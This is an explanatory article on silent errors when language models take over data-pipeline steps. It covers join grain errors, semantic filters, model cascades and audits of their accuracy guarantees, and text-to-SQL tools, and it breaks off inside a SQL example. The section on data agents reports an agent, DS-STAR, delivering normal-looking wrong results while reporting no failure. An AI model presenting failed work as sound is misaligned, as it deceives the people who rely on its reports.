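# Silent errors when learned models replace exact data pipelines

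## What an exact data pipeline guarantees and where models enter it

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that carries an organisation's records from sources such as tills, web forms and scanned letters to the tables and reports that people use. For decades engineers wrote each step as a fixed rule. Companies and governments now use large language models for some steps, since these models can read a scanned letter or turn an English question into a database query.

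The change matters because of how these systems fail. A *loud failure* comes with an error message or a refusal to answer, and someone has to spend time fixing the program and running it again. A *silent error* is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no error message or warning, so it goes straight into the report. Exact software produces silent errors too, as the following example of a very small shop shows.

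### A shop with two orders

The shop keeps its sales in two tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a manual page for a widely used database, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data. The first table, `orders`, has one row for each order:

| order_id | customer | total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | $100 |
| 2 | Ben | $50 |

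The second, `order_lines`, has one row for each item within an order:

| order_id | item | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kettle | $60 |
| 1 | toaster | $30 |
| 1 | mug | $10 |
| 2 | lamp | $50 |

People query tables like these in SQL, the standard language for doing so. For example, `SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders` is a query for the sum of the `total` column. The query engine, the software that runs it, reads the two rows, adds their totals and returns $150.

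The rows reached the tables through a process called ETL, for extract, transform, load. Each night, one program extracts the day's sales from the till. A second transforms them, for example by dropping test sales and rewriting "7th April 2021" as "20210407" so that every date has the same form. A third loads the result into the database. If the till sends the words "a hundred" for a column that takes only numbers, the load stops with an error, which is a loud failure.

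### Two guarantees

Exact, or deterministic, processing follows fixed rules, so the same query on the same rows normally gives the same answer. There are exceptions. According to PostgreSQL's *LIMIT and OFFSET*, a query for only some of the rows returns an unpredictable subset if it doesn't state a sort order, so a query for any one purchase may return Ana's on one run and Ben's on another. Some functions also vary by design, and Google Cloud's *Function volatility* explains how Spanner, its database, classifies functions by whether the same arguments always give the same result. The rows also change as sales come in. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, therefore call a computation replayable only if a second run on the same snapshot of the data, in the same software environment, gives the same result. An engineer can meet these conditions by stating the sort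 order, avoiding the variable functions and keeping the snapshot.

The second guarantee is that anyone can trace a figure back to rows. Database researchers call the record of where a result came from its provenance. One simple form is lineage, which *Data Provenance Aggregation and Structural Descriptors for Query-Template Identification* (2026) defines as the input rows that took part in producing an output row. A sum needs something richer than a list of rows, and Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, worked out what. They give every row a label and write the total as a formal expression. For the shop it reads

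p₁ ⊗ 100 + p₂ ⊗ 50

where p₁ stands for Ana's row, p₂ for Ben's, and the symbol ⊗ ties each amount to the row that supplied it. If Ben cancels, set p₂ to zero and p₁ to one, and the expression gives $100 without another run of the query. The alternative would be to store the total for every possible set of surviving orders. That means four totals for two orders and more than a million for twenty, whereas the size of the expression grows only polynomially with the database.

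### The wrong question, answered exactly

Neither guarantee covers whether the query matches the question that a person had in mind. Suppose the manager wants total sales in a report that can also show items, and whoever writes the query joins the two tables first. A join pairs each order with each of its lines:

| order_id | customer | total | item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | $100 | kettle |
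| 1 | Ana | $100 | toaster |
| 1 | Ana | $100 | mug |
| 2 | Ben | $50 | lamp |

The query then sums `total` as before:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders JOIN order_lines
  ON orders.order_id = order_lines.order_id;
```

The engine adds 100 + 100 + 100 + 50 and returns $350 every time the query runs, although the shop took $150. It reports no error because every column exists, every type is right, and it does exactly what the query specifies.

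Provenance does expose the mistake to a person who looks. In the notation of Amsterdamer and colleagues, a joined row carries the product of the labels of the rows that made it, so the faulty total is

p₁l₁ ⊗ 100 + p₁l₂ ⊗ 100 + p₁l₃ ⊗ 100 + p₂l₄ ⊗ 50

with l₁ to l₄ for the four lines. Ana's label p₁ turns up three times. Plain lineage would not help much here, since it merges the labels into one set and so lists Ana's order once.

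The error comes from a change in *grain*, meaning what one row of a table stands for. Kimball Group, the consultancy associated with the standard method of designing reporting databases, treats grain as a binding contract that designers settle before anything else. A loose description can easily hide the grain. In the example from TDWI's *Grain* (2026), "one row per sale" could mean a row per order, per line within an order, per shipment or per payment, each giving a different table. In the shop, `total` belongs to the order, but the join changed the grain to the order line, so the sum counted each total once per line. Summing either `total` from `orders` alone or `amount` from the lines gives $150.

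Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a guide for users of its reporting tool Looker, shows the same error in an example with three orders and six lines, where the true total is $124.84 but the computed total is $223.44. Looker avoids the error by counting each order's total once, which works only if someone has correctly specified which column identifies an order and how the tables relate. The error predates language models, and Huang, Damalapati and Wu (2023), in *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them*, found related errors in reporting tools that people had built.

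Testing on a small sample often misses this error. The faulty query returns the correct $50 for Ben's order alone, because one order with one line produces no repeats. Karayannidis (2026), in *Grain Theory*, gives a more realistic example. One table records revenue by customer, sales channel and date, the other records units sold by customer, product and date, and an engineer joins them on customer and date. For a customer with one channel and one product, the figures are right. With three channels and four products, the join makes twelve rows, and the report counts revenue four times and units three times. Karayannidis proposes rules that compute the grain of a result from the table definitions alone, before the pipeline touches any data, and compare it with the grain the designer declared. This check would catch this one family of silent errors before the pipeline runs. It depends on the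 designer declaring the right grain, and it cannot determine in advance whether a join will lose rows, as would happen if the shop sold a gift card and recorded an order with no lines.

### Four places where a model can enter

First, a model can *produce a value*. Say the shop also takes orders by email, and Ana writes that she will have the kettle, the toaster and the mug "for a hundred, as agreed". A model reads the message and puts 100 in the `total` column. If it puts 10 there instead, the load still succeeds because 10 is a valid number. Storage and later sums remain exact, but they use the wrong value.

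Traceability suffers most, because lineage now leads from the report back only as far as the stored 100. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes this problem in a project with journalists who extract officers' names from police use-of-force records. The project has more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and one file is 35 pages long. To be sure of a name the model returns, the journalists often have to review the file by hand. Asking the model which sentences it relied on did not solve this. Given the same question and only the cited sentences, a model returned the original answer in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, all now old models. The paper's method searches for a small set of sentences from which the same model does reproduce its answer. This leaves the reader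 far less to check, but the answer may still be wrong, because the model can repeat a misreading.

The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, covers the use of models to clean records, match those that describe the same thing, and add labels. It distinguishes methods in which the model outputs each value from methods in which the model writes a program to produce the values. A model that converts ten thousand dates one by one makes a separate judgement about each, but if it writes a program to convert them, a person can read, test and rerun that program.

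A model can also *judge rows*. Suppose the manager wants total sales of kitchen goods, but no column records which items are for the kitchen. A semantic operator is a database operation whose condition is written in ordinary language and judged by a model. Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* lists one, `AI.IF`, which filters rows on such a condition inside a SQL query. Google's BigQuery database chooses the model. For the shop, the model should accept the kettle, the toaster and the mug, and the engine then adds their amounts to get $100. If the model rejects the mug, the answer is $90. The engine still reads every row, applies the model's decisions consistently and adds without error, and a person can list the rows that passed. But no fixed rule determines which rows pass, so a second run may classify the mug differently.

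The third possibility is that the model *writes the query*, a task known as text-to-SQL. The manager types a question, the model turns it into SQL, and the engine runs that SQL as written. Execution is exact, so the saved query gives the same answer on the same data, and each figure can be traced to rows. The query is also short enough for someone who knows SQL to read. The risk is all in the translation from question to SQL, where a model might write something like the $350 query above.

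Dutta and Moharir describe an analyst who wants to know which region had the highest average revenue per active customer in the previous quarter, excluding trial accounts. A query could use total revenue instead of the average, include trial accounts, group by sales office, use the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal one, or match customers by name. With any of these errors, it would still run cleanly and return the name of a region. They also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 questions from BIRD, a public set of database questions with reference answers. When the model wrote SQL directly, 84 queries ran, but only 20 of them matched the reference answer and the other 64 returned something else. Of the 20 that matched, 11 failed the researchers' checks on the computation itself, much as the faulty sales query passes when the only order is Ben's. A test of one small model on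 100 questions doesn't indicate how the best systems would score, but it does show that a query running without error is weak evidence that it is correct.

People may not read these queries, however. Karayannidis argues in a companion paper, *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), that AI agents already write pipeline code faster than anyone can review it, and are no better than engineers at noticing a silently wrong result.

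Last, a model can *run the whole analysis*. A data agent plans a multi-step task, chooses the files, writes and runs code, and uses each result in the next step. *Data Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers everything from simple SQL chatbots to products sold as autonomous "AI data scientists", and sorts them by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey about privacy, contrasts a simple interface, which issues one query that the user could read, with a more autonomous agent, which builds its own queries, picks the sources and combines the results without anyone inspecting each action.

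An agent asked why the shop's March sales fell might pick the till exports over the `orders` table, decide whether refunds count, and write several queries and a script. The engine still executes each query exactly, but the model makes the choices between them, and later steps process a wrong intermediate table like any other. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited an agent called DS-STAR, which already checks its own work repeatedly, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580. In 405 of those, more than a third of all the tasks, it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. Yan and colleagues sorted the failures themselves and were presenting a competing system, so the exact split deserves some caution, but the individual cases are easy to recognise. In one, an agent had to set two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without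 specifying which entries matched, and so produced a tidy table of 25 rows, by the same mechanism that turned Ana's $100 into $300.

### A model whose mistakes cost only time

An earlier use of learned models in databases, as indexes, keeps the answer correct even when the model guesses wrong. An index lets a database find a record without reading the whole table. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the usual kind, a branching structure called a B-tree, with a model that predicts where the record is. If a million records are sorted by order number, starting at 1,000,000 with no gaps, a model with one multiplication and one addition can place order 1,000,009 at position 10. Real order numbers have gaps, so the guess may be a few hundred places off. The program then compares the order number at the predicted position with the requested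 one and, if they differ, searches outwards in growing steps until it finds the record.

The size of the model's error determines how long the search takes, and *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026) works out this relationship formally. If the search window doubles each time, a guess that is 1,000 places off needs about ten doublings to bring the record within range. Kraska and colleagues' first attempt was far too slow, at about 80,000 nanoseconds per guess against 300 for a B-tree, but it put no answer at risk. Their later designs were up to 70% faster than well-tuned B-trees and used about a tenth of the memory.

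This works because every record carries its own order number, so the program can check quickly and exactly whether it has found the right one. The model supplies only a starting point. In the four uses above, the model's output becomes the answer or decides it, and usually no such check is available. The shop could have caught the incorrect $350 figure by adding up the line amounts separately, which gives $150, but it has no second figure to check its kitchen sales against.

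People who accept all of this still disagree about how far models should go. One position lets a model process the rows itself, provided the system states its error rate. Another lets the model write the query but has an exact engine run it. A stricter position limits the model to definitions that people have approved, and the most permissive lets agents run the whole analysis with checks at each step. Supporters of these positions disagree about how often the answers are wrong, whether anyone can catch the errors before the answers are used, whether repeated runs give the same results, which errors carry into later calculations, and what has gone wrong in real use.

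## The case for letting a model process the rows, with a stated error rate

One of the shop's customer reviews reads "My third kettle from here this year." Most people would take that for a complaint. A database engine can count the reviews whose `type` column contains the word "complaint", but someone has to fill in that column first. A fixed rule that looks for words like "broken" or "refund" skips this review on every run.

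For people who want a model to process the rows, this example shows that the model should be compared with a word list or human readers, because the exact engine cannot answer the question. A word list misses such reviews, and employees have time to read only a few hundred of them, whereas a model can read them all. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *SEMA*, arguing that no single function defines the right answer here, since the result depends on the wording of the condition, the prompt and the choice of model.

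A model that reads everything but errs at an unknown rate would still be little use for a report, so the case for using one also depends on the system stating an error limit in advance and keeping to it. Databases have a precedent for this. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) points to approximate query processing, in which an engine reads only a sample of the rows and gives a statistical guarantee about the result. If a system's makers could guarantee that it finds at least 95% of the complaints, the manager would have something that no exact engine could have given her.

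### Conditions in plain English

The building block is the semantic operator. In the notation of SEMA, a query engine that Qi and colleagues built, the manager could count complaints by product like this:

```sql
SELECT product, COUNT(*)
FROM reviews
WHERE stars <= 3
  AND s'{review_text} is a complaint'
GROUP BY product;
```

The engine checks `stars <= 3` exactly, with almost no compute, then runs the model on each remaining review. SEMA also uses an auxiliary model to find exact conditions in the English request. For example, if the request is for valid reviews, the auxiliary model derives the rule that the text must not be "nan", a marker for a missing entry, and the engine drops those rows before the main model runs.

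The number of model calls depends on the operator. A filter needs one call per row. In its simplest form, a join on a condition written in English needs one call per pair of rows, so matching 1,000 reviews to 1,000 product descriptions takes a million calls. Sorting rows by a criterion written in English compares them two at a time, and the number of calls grows with the square of the number of rows.

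Three research systems are the usual points of reference. LOTUS adds semantic operators to the in-memory tables that data scientists use in Python, with faster algorithms for the costly operators and an accuracy guarantee for each one. Palimpzest uses an optimizer, Abacus, to search for a good combination of models and methods, although Sanmartino and colleagues note that it gives no statistical guarantee. DocETL handles complex documents and has a model rewrite the sequence of operations before running them. Commercial versions include `AI.IF` in BigQuery, `AI_FILTER` in the competing data warehouse Snowflake, and the COPILOT function in Microsoft Excel.

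*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski, 2026), a paper from Snowflake, reports that one semantic filter on a million-row table may require hundreds of thousands of model calls and take hours. The usual remedy is a model cascade, in which a cheap model decides the easy rows and passes the uncertain ones to an expensive model.

### How a cascade sorts 10,000 reviews

The cheap model, or proxy, first gives every row a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the condition holds. When the proxy is a language model, the score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the words "True" and "False". The expensive model has the unfortunate name of oracle. It is simply the model whose judgement the cascade tries to match, and it can be wrong. Two thresholds, a low one L and a high one H, then sort the rows. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, write the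 rule for a row x like this, with A(x) for the proxy's score and O(x) for the oracle's answer:

```
C(x) = 1      if A(x) ≥ H        (accept without asking the oracle)
C(x) = O(x)   if L ≤ A(x) < H    (ask the oracle)
C(x) = 0      if A(x) < L        (reject without asking the oracle)
```

Suppose the shop has 10,000 reviews, L is 0.2 and H is 0.9. The outcome might look like this:

| Proxy score | Reviews | Cascade selects | Oracle would select |
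|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 600 | 600 | 555 |
| from 0.2 up to 0.9 | 2,400 | 300 | 300 |
| below 0.2 | 7,000 | 0 | 45 |
| all | 10,000 | 900 | 900 |

The oracle reads 2,400 reviews instead of 10,000, a call rate of 24%. The cascade can't differ from the oracle in the middle band, so all disagreements come from the top and bottom bands. The proxy accepts 45 reviews in the top band that the oracle would reject, and rejects 45 in the bottom band that the oracle would accept.

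Two measures describe this. Write TP for the rows that both the cascade and the oracle select, FP for those that only the cascade selects, and FN for those that only the oracle selects. Then

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision and recall here are both 855 / 900, or 95%. Raising H protects precision and lowering L protects recall, but either change sends more rows to the oracle. A system has to track both measures. In Liskowski's example, a filter has 95% recall but 30% precision, and the many wrong rows it passes become spurious matches in later joins and inflate later counts.

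Nobody knows the last column of the table in advance, because filling it in would mean asking the oracle about every review. So the system asks the oracle about a sample, and chooses L and H from the answers. If the user sets a precision target γₚ, a recall target γᵣ and a failure probability δ, the system should choose the thresholds that call the oracle least while satisfying

Pr[ Precision ≥ γₚ and Recall ≥ γᵣ ] ≥ 1 − δ

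The probability is over the random choice of sample. With targets of 95% and δ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty should miss a target because of an unlucky sample. The formula doesn't limit how far the result falls short on those runs, and the user can't tell which runs they are.

### What the 95% is a percentage of

Suppose that 1,000 of the reviews are complaints in the judgement of a careful reader. The oracle finds 900 of them and selects nothing else. The cascade has 95% recall against the oracle, so it keeps 855 of those 900. That is 85.5% of the real complaints, although the system has met its 95% target in full. (The cascade also selected 45 reviews that the oracle rejects. If all of these happened to be complaints that the oracle had missed, the true figure would be 90%.)

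Multiplying 0.90 by 0.95 gives a safe minimum only because this oracle selects nothing irrelevant. If it had selected 1,000 reviews, of which 900 were complaints, a cascade with 95% recall against the oracle could drop 50 real complaints and keep 850, which is less than 95% of the 900.

The guarantee therefore limits how much accuracy a user loses by using the cheap model (the proxy) instead of the expensive one (the oracle). It doesn't limit the oracle's own errors. Liskowski calls it reasonable to treat the oracle's labels as the truth when the oracle is much more accurate than the proxy, but such an oracle can still miss a tenth of the complaints.

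The choice of oracle also matters, because a recall of 95% against one model does not guarantee 95% against another. In *SemReuse*, Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues (2027) gave the same 46 filter conditions to open models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Any two of the models agreed on 92% to 97% of the rows, but of the rows that at least one of them selected, they shared only 49% to 70%. Agreement was high because most rows fail any given condition. If two models each select 100 rows out of 1,000 and have 75 in common, they disagree on 50 rows and so agree on 95%, but they share 60% of the 125 rows that at least one of them selected.

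In another test, Tran-Truong and colleagues deliberately reversed 5% of the oracle's answers on a set of documents with known labels. Their system's guarantees still held and its certificate was valid because it reproduced the corrupted oracle's answers. But its precision against the real labels was 0.635, so more than a third of the rows it selected were wrong. LOTUS can also hide errors, because when it can't interpret a garbled reply from the model, it counts the reply as a yes and selects the row without an error message.

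### The audit of November 2026

One could accept all this and still want the guarantee, since it is better to know how far the results may be from a good model's than not to know. Marchant and colleagues tested whether systems that offer such guarantees meet them, focusing on LOTUS and ScaleDoc, a system for filtering large document collections. The LOTUS guarantee builds on SUPG, an older method that tunes a single threshold for either precision or recall, and extends it to both at once. ScaleDoc's guarantee is for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are, and Marchant and colleagues tested it against that score.

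The auditors used 23 filtering tasks, from legal opinions and product reviews to video frames, with between 1,000 and 973,085 rows. Pairing most tasks with two proxies gave 42 benchmarks. On each benchmark, every system tuned its thresholds 1,000 times, with a fresh random sample each time, and the auditors compared the results with the oracle's answers for the whole table. At δ = 0.05, about 50 misses in 1,000 runs would be consistent with the guarantee. The auditors called a guarantee unsound on a benchmark only if the miss rate was above 5% after they allowed for chance in the simulation.

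With a 95% target, LOTUS's guarantee was unsound on 90.5% of the benchmarks (38 of 42) and ScaleDoc's on 64.3% (27 of 42). On the benchmarks where each system failed the test, LOTUS missed its target in 86% of runs on average and ScaleDoc in 38%, against the 5% allowed. With a 70% target, ScaleDoc's guarantee was unsound on only 16.7% of benchmarks, but LOTUS's was still unsound on 71.4%.

The two systems differ more in how far they fell short. For LOTUS, the lower of precision and recall had a median of 0.60 and a worst case of 0.19, when the user had asked for 0.95. ScaleDoc's median F1 score was 0.945, but its worst was 0.09. A ScaleDoc user would usually get good results and occasionally very poor ones, and the output would look the same either way.

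Marchant and colleagues also looked for causes by reading the papers and briefly examining the code, but they didn't test which flaw was responsible. One suspected cause in LOTUS is how it calculates its margin of error. It estimates the spread as √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of correct rows among the highest-scoring ones in the sample. If the top ten are all correct, μ is 1 and the spread is zero, which the system takes to mean that all such rows are correct. But if only 80% of them were, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about 11% of the time. They also report that LOTUS draws its sample mostly from high-scoring rows, and that the released code doesn't correct for this when it computes precision. It also searches many possible low thresholds and keeps one that appears to pass, without allowing for the chance that some will pass by luck.

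ScaleDoc's analysis has the same gap in handling multiple candidates. Neither its published algorithm for choosing thresholds nor its code takes the failure rate δ as an input, so a user who asks for 1% instead of 10% gets the same procedure.

These auditors were testing rivals of a system they had built themselves, and they rewrote LOTUS's threshold search to make it fast enough for large tables. They have published their code and data, so others can check their work. There is also a partial check from Sanmartino and colleagues, who rebuilt LOTUS's method inside their own engine. They found that 7.6% of queries missed the recall target and 7.1% missed the precision target, where 5% would have been acceptable. That is a much milder failure than the auditors found, but Sanmartino and colleagues used lower targets (50%, 70% and 90%) and different models and datasets. They attribute the misses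 to the way errors combine across several filters, not to the margin of error within one. So LOTUS's method doesn't fail badly everywhere, and how badly it fails seems to depend heavily on the data. That is little comfort to users, because a guarantee should hold without their having to know in advance whether the data are easy.

Snowflake's method, which Liskowski calls SUPG-IT, wasn't part of the test. Marchant and colleagues criticise its design for inheriting LOTUS's approximations and for rechecking its thresholds after every batch with statistics that are valid for only one check. Liskowski reports F1 scores of at least 0.95 on six benchmarks at the method's best settings. The method can therefore perform well, but these scores don't show how often it meets a guarantee stated in advance. Even less published evidence is available for Google. Liskowski, writing for a competitor, describes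 work on BigQuery and on AlloyDB, another Google database, that replaces the expensive model entirely with a small trained one, at a tenth of the cost or less, and with no statistical guarantee on precision or recall.

### What a sound guarantee costs

Two methods passed the audit, with no certified violations across four accuracy targets and three values of δ. One is ACTIS, which the auditors developed. The other is an extension of BARGAIN, two of whose authors also worked on DocETL. The published version of BARGAIN handles one threshold, and its authors added a version for two thresholds to their public code in June 2026.

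BARGAIN and one version of ACTIS handle repeated checks properly by treating the test as a betting game. If a system labels 100 rows with the oracle, checks the result, and labels 100 more whenever the check fails, it will eventually hit a lucky streak, and an ordinary statistical test will give a false pass. In the betting version, the system starts with a capital of 1 and bets, at each new oracle label, that the recall target holds. If the target does not hold, the bets lose or break even on average, and the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. With δ = 0.05 split evenly between precision and recall, α is 0.025, so the capital must reach 40 before the system may trust a recall threshold. Because the bound holds at every step, the system can check after every batch and stop at any time.

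ACTIS also tests its thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the safest and stopping at the first that fails. This avoids the standard correction for testing many candidates. With 50 low and 500 high thresholds, that correction would divide δ by 25,000, the number of possible pairs.

The default version of ACTIS gives up some of this rigour to use fewer labels. It relies on an approximation that is strictly valid only for large samples, and it adds three safety checks. Without these checks, ACTIS violated its guarantee in 3.6% of settings at δ = 0.05, and on the worst benchmark it missed the target in 23.2% of runs.

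All this requires more calls to the oracle. Here is the share of rows that each method sent to the oracle on five of the benchmarks, with a 95% target and δ = 0.05. "Best possible" is what someone who already knew all the oracle's answers could achieve, and an asterisk marks an unsound guarantee.

| Task and proxy | Rows | Best possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, image model | 50,000 | 0.0% | 19.6% | 100.0% | 5.1% |
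| Reviews, GPT-5.6-luna | 10,000 | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% | 7.4%* |
| Jackson video, image model | 973,085 | 35.4% | 45.0% | 81.5% | 25.7%* |
| Court opinions, GPT-5.6-luna | 1,000 | 44.5% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 22.3%* |
| Wikipedia, Llama-3.2-1B | 10,000 | 91.7% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 55.6%* |

On reviews, LOTUS's cost of 7.4% is too low to meet the target, since even a method with perfect knowledge would need at least 10.2%. LOTUS kept its cost down by dropping rows it should have kept or accepting rows it should have checked. On the ImageNet task, only about one photo in a thousand matches. BARGAIN samples evenly, so it found too few matches to learn from and sent every row to the oracle. This costs more than having no cascade, because the user also pays for the proxy. ACTIS samples more heavily where a match is likely and corrects for that in its calculations. It did at least as well as BARGAIN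 on 39 of the 42 benchmarks.

The savings can still be modest. Processing the 10,000 reviews cost $1.60 in model fees with ACTIS and $2.50 with BARGAIN. With a weak proxy there is hardly any saving, as the Wikipedia row shows, and the manager might as well send every review to the oracle. So a stated error rate is achievable, but the large savings that made cascades attractive came partly from exceeding that rate.

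### Using old answers again

Another way to save calls is to reuse earlier results, as SemReuse does. If an analyst has already searched a collection for documents about sport and now wants those about baseball, the documents that failed the first filter shouldn't need a second reading. SemReuse stores each filter's result, and when a new condition arrives, a language model classifies it as equivalent to an old one, narrower, broader or incompatible. The system provisionally accepts or rejects rows on that basis, then checks a random sample of them with the oracle. If the sample can't support the recall target, the system sends more groups of rows to the oracle until the target is supported. Misclassifying a condition costs money but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

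SemReuse cut calls by a factor of 2.4 to 15.4 on document collections where human-made labels served as the oracle, but by only about 1.05 with real models as the oracle. Tran-Truong and colleagues traced the difference to the models' inconsistency. They listed 24 cases in which one condition plainly implies another and checked each model's selections against them across 2,000 documents. Llama-3.1-8B's selections were fully consistent with one of the 24, Qwen2.5-14B's with two and Mistral Small's with four. Qwen and Mistral rejected, as not about science, more than 60% of the documents they had accepted as being about medicine. The audit caught the resulting errors, but repairing them used up nearly all the savings. When the researchers switched the audit off, the number of calls halved and recall fell to 0.69.

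These were small models, and stronger ones may be more consistent. But the result is evidence against assuming that a model's judgements obey the logic an exact database can rely on.

### Two filters in a row

Most real questions have more than one condition. Suppose the manager wants complaints that also ask for a refund, and there are 1,000 of them. If each filter finds 85.5% of these reviews, as in the example above, and their misses are unrelated, the query returns 0.855 × 0.855 = 73.1% of them, or 731. With a third such filter, it returns 625. In both cases, each filter's report would still show its 95% target as met.

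Even this calculation is optimistic, because the misses may be related and because recall over all complaints is a poor guide to recall over the ones the manager wants. Sanmartino and colleagues give the example of finding medical images that show signs of both pneumonia and lung cancer. If 1,000 scans show pneumonia and 50 of those also show cancer, a pneumonia filter with 95% recall may miss 50 scans, and these could be the same 50 that also show cancer. The query would then find none of the scans it was meant to find, even though every filter met its recall guarantee.

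δ has a similar problem. Snowflake's engine divides a table among several workers, and each tunes its own thresholds. Liskowski notes that the workers' failure probabilities add up in the worst case. Ten workers with δ = 0.05 each could leave a 50% chance that at least one fails.

Stretto, an engine by Sanmartino and colleagues, instead sets a single target for the whole query. It runs every candidate model on the same 100 sampled rows, uses the recorded answers to simulate many possible pipelines, and compares each pipeline's final output with that of a "golden plan", which uses the best model at every step. This lets it allow more error at the steps where that saves the most. To reach 90% recall over two filters, each filter needs about 95% if they share the error equally, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. If a small model handles one filter almost perfectly, the other needs only about 90%, and a smaller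 model may be enough for it too.

In tests on five datasets, with 60 to 80 queries each, Stretto met its targets at about the promised rate and ran 1.6 times as fast as the LOTUS-style method. A variant that split the target evenly took 19% longer than Stretto, and one that assumed errors were unrelated missed at least one target on three of the five datasets. Marchant and colleagues object that Stretto uses the same sample to choose a plan and to certify it, which favours plans that did well on that sample by chance. The objection is sound in principle, though the tests didn't show much harm from reusing the sample.

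The golden plan's answers still come from a model, so they can be wrong. When Sanmartino and colleagues compared it with human labels on 15 queries, it came close but sometimes fell slightly short of the target. For high-stakes work they recommend tuning against human labels, so that the guarantee is about the truth. This answers the main objection to letting a model process the rows, and the extra work is manageable. Under Stretto's statistical assumptions, the sample must contain at least 58 complaints, and the plan must find all of them, before the system can be 95% sure that the plan's recall is at least 95%. If one review in ten is a complaint, employees would have to read about 580 reviews for each new question, and more if the plan misses any complaints.

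Sometimes even the best model isn't good enough for any plan to reach the target, as measured against human labels. Stretto then reports this to the user and falls back to the golden plan, so the manager knows about the failure before she uses the count.

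## The case for letting a model write the query and an exact engine run it

Counting complaints takes a model to read the reviews, because no column records which ones are complaints. The dates and amounts of sales are already in columns, so the manager needs only the SQL to add up March sales. A model can write that SQL from her question, and the engine can run it.

People who favour this arrangement argue that it confines the model's mistakes to the query, where they can be fixed. A query contains perhaps a dozen choices by the model, and if one is wrong, correcting that line fixes every row. Users can also rerun the saved query later, knowing that both figures were calculated the same way.

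Having a model write the query is also cheap, because the model never reads the rows. Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested ten text-to-SQL systems in *NL2SQLBench*. With DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, the model fees were between $0.0015 and about $0.08 a question. By comparison, filtering 10,000 reviews with the ACTIS cascade cost $1.60.

SQL can also express almost any question that the stored columns can answer, such as which customers bought a kettle last spring and have bought nothing since, whereas a fixed report covers only the questions its designers expected.

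### Uber and OpenAI

Uber's data platform handles about 1.2 million interactive queries a month. Khune, Busch and Johnson (2024) estimate in *QueryGPT* that an employee takes about ten minutes to write a query and that their tool produces one in about three minutes. A limited release drew about 300 users a day, and 78% said it saved them time over writing a query from scratch.

The first version of Uber's tool looked up the tables and sample queries most similar to the question and passed them to a model. It worked with seven tables but got worse as Uber added more. Some tables had over 200 columns and took up 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), while the largest model available accepted 32,000. After about 20 redesigns, Uber split the job into separate model calls. The first assigns the question to a business area such as trips or advertising. The second picks the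 tables, which the user approves or edits. The third removes irrelevant columns before the model drafts the SQL.

OpenAI's tool has a much wider scope. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. One employee complained that some tables include logged-out users and some don't, and that telling them apart takes "tons of time". The tool therefore draws on past queries, descriptions by staff who know the data, and the code that produces each table, which often clarifies what the column names leave ambiguous. According to VentureBeat, two engineers built it in three months. It covered 90,000 tables by the time ByteByteGo interviewed the head of the team for *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. It also plans multi-step analyses, so it is partly a data agent, but its figures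 still come from SQL that an exact engine runs. *Bridging Natural Language and SQL with Generative AI* (Gibson) describes a similar assistant at Salesforce for questions about the company's infrastructure.

Uber's and OpenAI's own engineers wrote these accounts and reported speed and daily use, but not the share of answers that were right. The accounts are therefore good evidence that people find such tools worth using, but weak evidence about accuracy.

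There is better evidence that models are improving quickly. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, spent about 840 hours labelling the mistakes in 4,602 wrong queries. In the three set-ups they tested with both models, the number of mistakes fell from 1,117 with GPT-3.5 to 640 with its successor GPT-4o, both of which are now old.

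### From question to query

Suppose the shop's database has grown to 40 tables, and the manager asks how much the shop sold in March 2026. Hou and colleagues divide the work of writing the query into selecting tables and columns, drafting, and revising.

The system first narrows the 40 tables to the few it needs, because a long prompt costs more and distracts the model. It should keep `orders` and link "sold" to the `total` column and "March" to `order_date`. CHESS, one of the ten systems, filters in stages and uses about 79 model calls and 308,000 tokens per question. TA-SQL has the model write a throwaway query and keeps whatever tables and columns appear in it. This takes one call and about 4,200 tokens, and the selection is nearly as good. Mistakes in this step carry through to the final query. When Hou and colleagues gave TA-SQL exactly the right tables and columns, its share of correct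 answers rose from 59.7% to 69.1%.

Next the model drafts the query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE MONTH(order_date) = 3 AND YEAR(order_date) = 2026;
```

*MCI-SQL* (2026) traced each of its errors to the first step that caused it. The drafting step caused the most, mainly through wrong filters based on misunderstood business rules.

The system then runs the draft. Some databases have `MONTH` and `YEAR` functions and some don't. The shop's doesn't, so the engine returns an error message. The system sends the message and the draft back to the model, which tries again:

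```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
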